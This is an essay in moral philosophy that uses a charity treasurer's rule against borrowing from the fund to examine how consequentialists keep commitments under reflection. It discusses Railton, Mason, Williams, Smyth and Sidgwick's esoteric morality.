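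Elinor Mason replied to Cocking and Oakley in 1998. According to Baker and Maguire, she argues that a consequentialist should judge the results of her general disposition to form and keep friendships, rather than the results of each friendship. The consequentialist then doesn't have to give up a friendship because it does a little less good than some alternative, and might have to give it up only if the disposition stopped being justified.

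Cocking and Oakley could say that every friendship is still conditional, just less directly. Baker and Maguire think the objection weakens the further the condition is from the particular friend. But they note that the agent's belief in results then plays a smaller part in organising her life, because her other commitments determine more of what she does.

### Ways of life and single acts

What the treasurer does on Friday depends on whether she judges the results of each refusal, of her rule, or of her general habit of keeping firm rules.

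| What she tests | When she would give it up | What she does on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| This refusal | If making the loan would do more good | Makes the loan |
| Her rule against borrowing | If she could live by another rule that did more good | Refuses |
| Her habit of keeping firm rules | If she would do more good without it | Refuses |

Railton's condition applies to ways of life, so it is closest to the last two rows. Suppose she reviews her rule every January, using the record of past loans at similar charities. If the rule still does more good than any other she could live by, she keeps it for another year and refuses every loan. Friday's loan is not evidence against the rule, because she knew when she adopted it that it would forbid some good loans. She can believe that only results justify her rule and still keep it firmly, if she has come to care about keeping it as Juan cares about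 Linda.

That makes her reliable, but it doesn't answer her question about Friday, which concerns a single act. Baker and Maguire distinguish two views about how a good commitment bears on such an act. Hare, Railton, and Pettit and Brennan judge the act by its own results, so an agent can have the commitments she ought to have and still do wrong by acting on them. Mason holds that she ought to do what the best commitments require.

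On Mason's view, the treasurer would be right to refuse her neighbour. But the results of refusing would no longer settle whether it was right, and Smart would ask why she should defer to a commitment when she knows that acting on it will do less good. On Railton's view, the results do settle this, and they make the refusal wrong. She can be a treasurer whom donors trust as long as her way of life passes Railton's test, but she is justified in turning her neighbour away only if the refusal itself passes, and in an exception case it fails.

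## Whether reflection wears the rule away

A treasurer who reviews her rule each January can keep it all year, as long as she doesn't also review it whenever somebody asks for a loan. But she knows why she has the rule, and with every request she can ask again whether it is doing any good. The argument that she therefore can't keep the rule has five premises.

1. She keeps the rule only for its results.
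2. She can always ask whether keeping it serves those results in the case before her.
3. Sometimes the answer is plainly no.
4. Whenever the answer is no, she is justified in making an exception.
5. Enough exceptions leave her with nothing but case-by-case judgement.

If all five are true, an agent who goes on reflecting will end up without a rule, though she never decides to give it up. Lyons reached a similar result by adding exceptions to a moral code on paper, whereas here one person loses her rule over the course of a year.

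### Four reasonable loans

Suppose the treasurer makes Friday's loan and it goes well. She then makes three more, amending her rule to fit each time.

| Loan | Her reason | Her rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Friday: £2,000 for her neighbour's course | The money to repay it is in her own savings account | Never borrow unless I can repay the money myself |
| May: £3,000 to replace a volunteer's van | An insurer has promised in writing to pay the volunteer in ten days | Never borrow without written proof that the money is coming |
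| August: £1,200 for a friend's rent | The friend starts a new job next week and has always paid her back | Never borrow unless I am sure of getting the money back |
| November: £1,500 to stop a family's eviction | There is a 20% risk of losing the money, but eviction would do far more than £300 of harm | Never borrow unless it is for the best |

A trustee could check the first two versions of the rule by looking at a bank statement or a letter. Only the treasurer can apply the third, since only she knows whether she is sure. It would let her make all twenty of the loans that looked safe in the earlier example, at a net loss of £11,000. So the rule stops protecting the fund in August. It still forbids the few loans she thinks are risky but worthwhile, until November's amendment permits these too. From then on, it forbids only loans she already thinks are a mistake, so it never stops her from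 doing anything.

She need not have been careless at any point. All four loans may have been better than leaving the money alone.

### Whether she has to ask

Alexander and Emily Sherwin defend something like premise 2 in the paper where they call rules a kind of lie. Their example is the rule "stop at intersections". They think a driver who wants to travel safely and understands that the rule is only a rough guide to doing so has no rational choice but to judge for herself.

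But judging takes time, and so does deciding whether to judge. Railton describes how this threatens a regress. It seems that before a person deliberates about an act, she should work out how long to deliberate, and before that, how long to spend working that out, and so on. His solution is that she should often skip the question and rely on settled habits of giving some decisions more thought than others. Asking can itself do harm, as it could if a tightrope walker reflected halfway across on the value of keeping his concentration.

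So someone who cares only about results can have a good reason not to ask whether following her rule today will produce the best ones. She can always ask, as premise 2 says, but that doesn't mean she always should. Not asking slows the erosion of her rule but doesn't stop it. Her neighbour may raise the question, and a habit of not asking, like Holton's refusal to reconsider, doesn't help when she already knows that breaking the rule would be better.

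### Whether one exception supports the next

"Making an exception" can mean breaking a rule once or changing it. A driver who goes through a red light to get a bleeding passenger to hospital doesn't conclude that she may do the same on her way home. Likewise, the treasurer could make Friday's loan and leave her ban unchanged. In May, the volunteer would then be asking her to break a complete ban, not to extend an existing exception.

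But if she breaks the unchanged ban whenever breaking it is better, her rule has not worn away by November. It was already a rule of thumb on the first Friday, and the later loans only made this easier to see. On this reading, premise 4 is the familiar claim that a rational agent does what it knows best serves its aims. An agent who accepts this claim has no binding rule even before she starts to reflect, while one who has found a good reason to reject it can keep her rule however much she reflects.

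The erosion argument adds something new only if exceptions turn into amendments. Whether one amendment leads to another depends on the reason she gives for it. The reason "the loan was better" applies to all four loans, but "the loan was better, and anyone could see from my bank statement that I could repay it" applies only to the first. If that was her reason, she can turn the volunteer down in May without contradicting herself.

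She would probably feel foolish doing so, because an insurer's written promise is nearly as good as money in the bank. But a line can be worth keeping even when the cases on either side of it hardly differ. People don't become wiser overnight when they turn eighteen, but that is a poor argument for letting seventeen-year-olds vote, since it would apply equally to any other voting age.

One loan can also lead to the next by making it more tempting, and this counts against the first loan. Friday's loan does £500 of good. If losing the rule would cost the charity £11,000, the loan stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance of losing the rule by more than about 4.5 percentage points. In an exception case the increase is smaller than this by definition, but it is much less clear how the treasurer could know that.

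### What else she might notice

The argument gives no reason to expect that a person who reflects on a rule will find only reasons to loosen it. The treasurer's ban lets her keep all £40,000 in one bank, so an honest review might lead her to divide the money between two. If she reflects for a year and adds four permissions but no restrictions, she has probably been looking for permissions, like the people Yudkowsky noticed who think they have outgrown their moral rules.

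She may also remember her mistakes. The earlier loan that looked 99% safe had an expected gain of £395. Suppose she recalls that two of the last twenty loans that looked this safe went wrong. If the true chance of success is 90%, the loan has an expected loss of £550, so reflecting on her own record removes her reason to make an exception.

This won't save every rule, because in a true exception case she has already taken her record into account. So premise 3 is still true, but its "sometimes" covers fewer cases than she is likely to think when she is deciding.

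### Caring about the rule for its own sake

The treasurer could also make premise 1 false by learning to care about keeping faith with the donors, as Railton's tennis player learned to care about the game. She would still know why she had set out to care, and she might go on asking whether it was worth the trouble. But as Railton puts it, "Contingency is not expendability": someone can hold a conditional commitment without reviewing it every day.

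The young John Stuart Mill's experience is less encouraging. According to *Mill on Ethics & Religion*, his teachers relied on praise and blame, reward and punishment, to attach his feelings to the right conduct. During a mental crisis, he came to see these attachments as artificial and mechanical. Mill later concluded that analysis can dissolve moral feelings that education has merely instilled, but that those with a natural basis, such as the desire to live in unity with other people, survive.

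Bernard Williams tried to explain in his last book how a value could survive an account of its usefulness. Queloz (2018), in *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality*, takes the book to be about practices that are useful only because people don't engage in them for their usefulness. Truthfulness is Williams's main example. People need to know about dangers and opportunities that they can't observe for themselves, so they pool their information. But one person's honesty mostly benefits others. If people were honest only when it benefited them, too many would take from the pool and put nothing reliable into it. Truthfulness is therefore useful only if people value it for its own sake. By contrast, most people eat fruit because they like it, but if they stopped liking it they could still eat it for their health.

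The treasurer's loyalty resembles truthfulness, since donors want someone whose honesty doesn't depend on her estimate of its benefits each time. Could she understand this and remain loyal? Queloz argues that a utilitarian who values truthfulness for its own sake is trying to believe two incompatible things:

- Truthfulness is valuable in itself.
- Truthfulness is valuable only for its results.

Williams keeps the first thought and replaces the second with the thought that people meet certain human needs by valuing truthfulness for itself. This is consistent with the first thought because it explains why people value truthfulness without changing their reasons for telling the truth.

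Williams also held that usefulness isn't enough. People must be able to make sense of the value from the inside, by connecting it with their emotions and with other things they care about. Perhaps Mill could not do this with the feelings his teachers gave him. The treasurer may find it easier, because keeping faith with the donors is connected to honesty, to respect for people who trusted her, and to the shame she would feel at letting them down.

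To accept this solution, however, she has to stop believing that only results matter, or she is back with the incompatible pair. A person can know how a value arose and still keep it, but keeping it is much harder if she believes it is only a tool. This still doesn't settle Friday's decision. Queloz says that Williams's account doesn't tell anyone whether to be truthful in a particular situation, and the treasurer could likewise value her loyalty for itself and still think that her neighbour's lost year outweighs it.

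### Reflection and the loss of ethical knowledge

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams argued that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. The claim depends on what he called "thick" concepts, which both describe actions and guide them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) gives his examples of *coward*, *lie*, *brutality* and *gratitude*. People who share such a concept can use it to know things, such as that a particular beating was brutal. If they lose the concept and the way of life that goes with it, they lose that knowledge too.

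Suppose the treasurer grew up among people who called any private use of a charity's money "dipping into the till", and she knew decent people didn't do it. Then she studies ethics, comes to see the phrase as a device for protecting funds, and eventually stops using the concept in her own thinking. She has lost the concept she used to form her old belief, even though she hasn't discovered that the belief was false, and calculating expected losses won't give her the same knowledge back. Losing a concept isn't always bad, though. People once had many words for condemning women who lived as they pleased, and we are better off no longer thinking in those terms.

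In *The inevitability of inauthenticity*, Nicholas Smyth argues that reflective beings can't avoid some alienation of this kind. When a man steps back from his loyalty to a friend, Smyth suggests, he is in effect defending it to an imaginary person who doesn't share it. His affection for the friend and their years together mean nothing to that person, so he has to appeal to something the person does value, such as the general benefits of loyalty. At best, he shows that his loyalty is a good thing to have, not that his friend deserves it.

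People often think in both ways without difficulty, but trouble begins when the two favour different acts. Smyth borrows an example from the philosopher Edward Craig, in which some poor and frightened people make someone king to save themselves from early and violent death. When a rebellion breaks out, the king orders them into battle, where they face that same death. If they are loyal only because the king keeps them safe, they should walk away, and then he can't keep anyone safe. The king needs subjects whose loyalty doesn't depend on his usefulness, just as the donors need a treasurer who won't borrow even when borrowing is harmless.

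Smyth concludes that Williams can't fairly hold this alienation against Hare's two levels of moral thinking, because it affects any reflective person. He thinks Williams's own defence of truthfulness has the same fault, since it supports truthfulness by relating it to other things people value. This is less damaging if the defence is only an explanation, as Queloz says. The explanation can't give the treasurer a reason to be loyal, but it doesn't take away the reasons she already has, unless she thinks the only good reasons are those she could give to an outsider.

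She shouldn't think that. Smyth points out that consequentialists also start from a conviction they don't defend in this way, such as that suffering is bad. If the treasurer set aside everything she couldn't justify to someone who didn't already care about it, she would lose her concern for her neighbour along with her loyalty to the donors, and would have no reason to make the loan either.

Smyth gives a good argument that a reflective person's commitments can always come into conflict with her reasons for having them. He doesn't show how often such conflicts lead her to give up the commitment. His only remedy is to stop looking at the commitment from outside and go back to living by it. Other philosophers have considered stronger remedies that keep people from looking at it from outside in the first place.

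### Keeping the reasons secret

Henry Sidgwick thought that an act might be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly. In a passage of *The Methods of Ethics*, reprinted in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* (2006), he argues that utilitarians have strong reasons to want most people to go on believing that secrecy can't make a bad act good. He concludes that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret", and that the doctrine that a secret morality is useful should be kept secret too.

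This might preserve the rules of people who never hear the argument, but it doesn't help the treasurer, who has heard it. On Sidgwick's view, she may make Friday's loan as long as she keeps quiet about it. If the danger is that people who understand a rule will stop keeping it, his solution doesn't remove that danger, because it no longer holds the few who understand the rule to it.

Secrecy also has drawbacks for everyone else. Suppose that the charity's donors begin giving money expressly for short loans to people in difficulty. The ban on borrowing used to protect their trust, but keeping it would now betray that trust. Anyone who knows what the ban is for can see that it has to change. If only a few people know, everyone depends on those few to notice and to be honest about it, and nobody can check them. Sidgwick himself warned that concealment would usually seriously harm the agent's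 own habits of truthfulness (quoted on the blog ombhurbhuva, 2018).

The doctrine is also hard to defend in public. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer did so in a book on Sidgwick and admitted that, arguably, they should not have written the chapter. They defended including it on the grounds that leaving it out would have made utilitarianism look indefensible, which could also have bad consequences. Smyth replies that believers in a secret utilitarianism ought to want most people to find it indefensible. He suspects that they published because they love philosophy. That is a guess, and they might answer that few people read academic books on Sidgwick. But if he is right, reflection failed to wear a commitment away in this case.

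### Forgetting the reasons

Secrecy doesn't help the treasurer because she knows the secret herself. Railton considers a more thorough measure than secrecy. He imagines an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity terribly to the extent that people don't follow a Kantian morality, which judges acts by principles and not by their results. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory and make sure that nobody thought of it again.

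Railton denies that this would refute consequentialism, since whether a theory is true and whether people should believe it are separate questions, as they are in other subjects.

The treasurer could similarly have a hypnotist make her forget why she has her rule and leave her convinced that borrowing from the fund is simply wrong. Her rule would then be safe from the erosion argument, because she would no longer accept its first premise. But if the donors started giving money for loans, she would keep refusing to make them and have no reason to suspect that anything was wrong. In Railton's story, people who had forgotten consequentialism would likewise not know that they could stop being Kantians when the demon died.

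Whether forgetting is worthwhile depends on how likely the rule is to become harmful. Suppose that forgetting would save the charity £11,000 in mistaken loans, but that if the donors' wishes changed, an unthinking ban would do £4,000 of harm a year for ten years. Forgetting then has better results only if the chance of such a change is below 27.5%. The treasurer would have to estimate this chance before she saw the hypnotist, and could not correct it afterwards. If she kept her memory and reviewed the rule each January, the charity would lose at most £4,000 before she noticed the change, but she might reason her way out of the rule between reviews.

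She would also lose some control over her own life. Railton observes that people form many of their deepest commitments when they are young, in a particular family and class. He thinks they lose autonomy if they never examine these commitments, although they needn't question everything at once. A treasurer who can't remember why she keeps her rule can still keep it, but she can't decide whether she still endorses it.

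### Half-believing a myth

Few people can make themselves forget that a rule is sometimes wrong, but many manage to avoid examining it closely. Alexander lists self-deception and myths about the law's authority among the ways to get people to follow rules even when they have no reason to. The myth would presumably be that following the rule is always right, which he and Sherwin call a lie.

The treasurer might tell herself that any loan from the fund is theft. To keep believing this, she would have to avoid dwelling on how the £2,000 would be back by Monday. This would be less harmful than forgetting what the rule was for, because she could still find that out if she let herself look. But if she had trained herself not to look at the loans that count against her rule, she would find it hard to notice when there were many of them.

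In *Legal Rules and Social Reform*, Sherwin (1999) doubts that sanctions or deception can ever be fully effective. She thinks a legal system depends heavily on a habit of obedience, which law may disrupt if it departs too far from what people already do and believe.

A myth can also be undermined by one counterexample. Once the treasurer sees one loan that plainly isn't theft, she loses the only reason she gave herself for refusing the others, including the two that would cost the charity £10,000 each. If she had known from the start that her rule forbade some good loans, finding one would not have surprised her.
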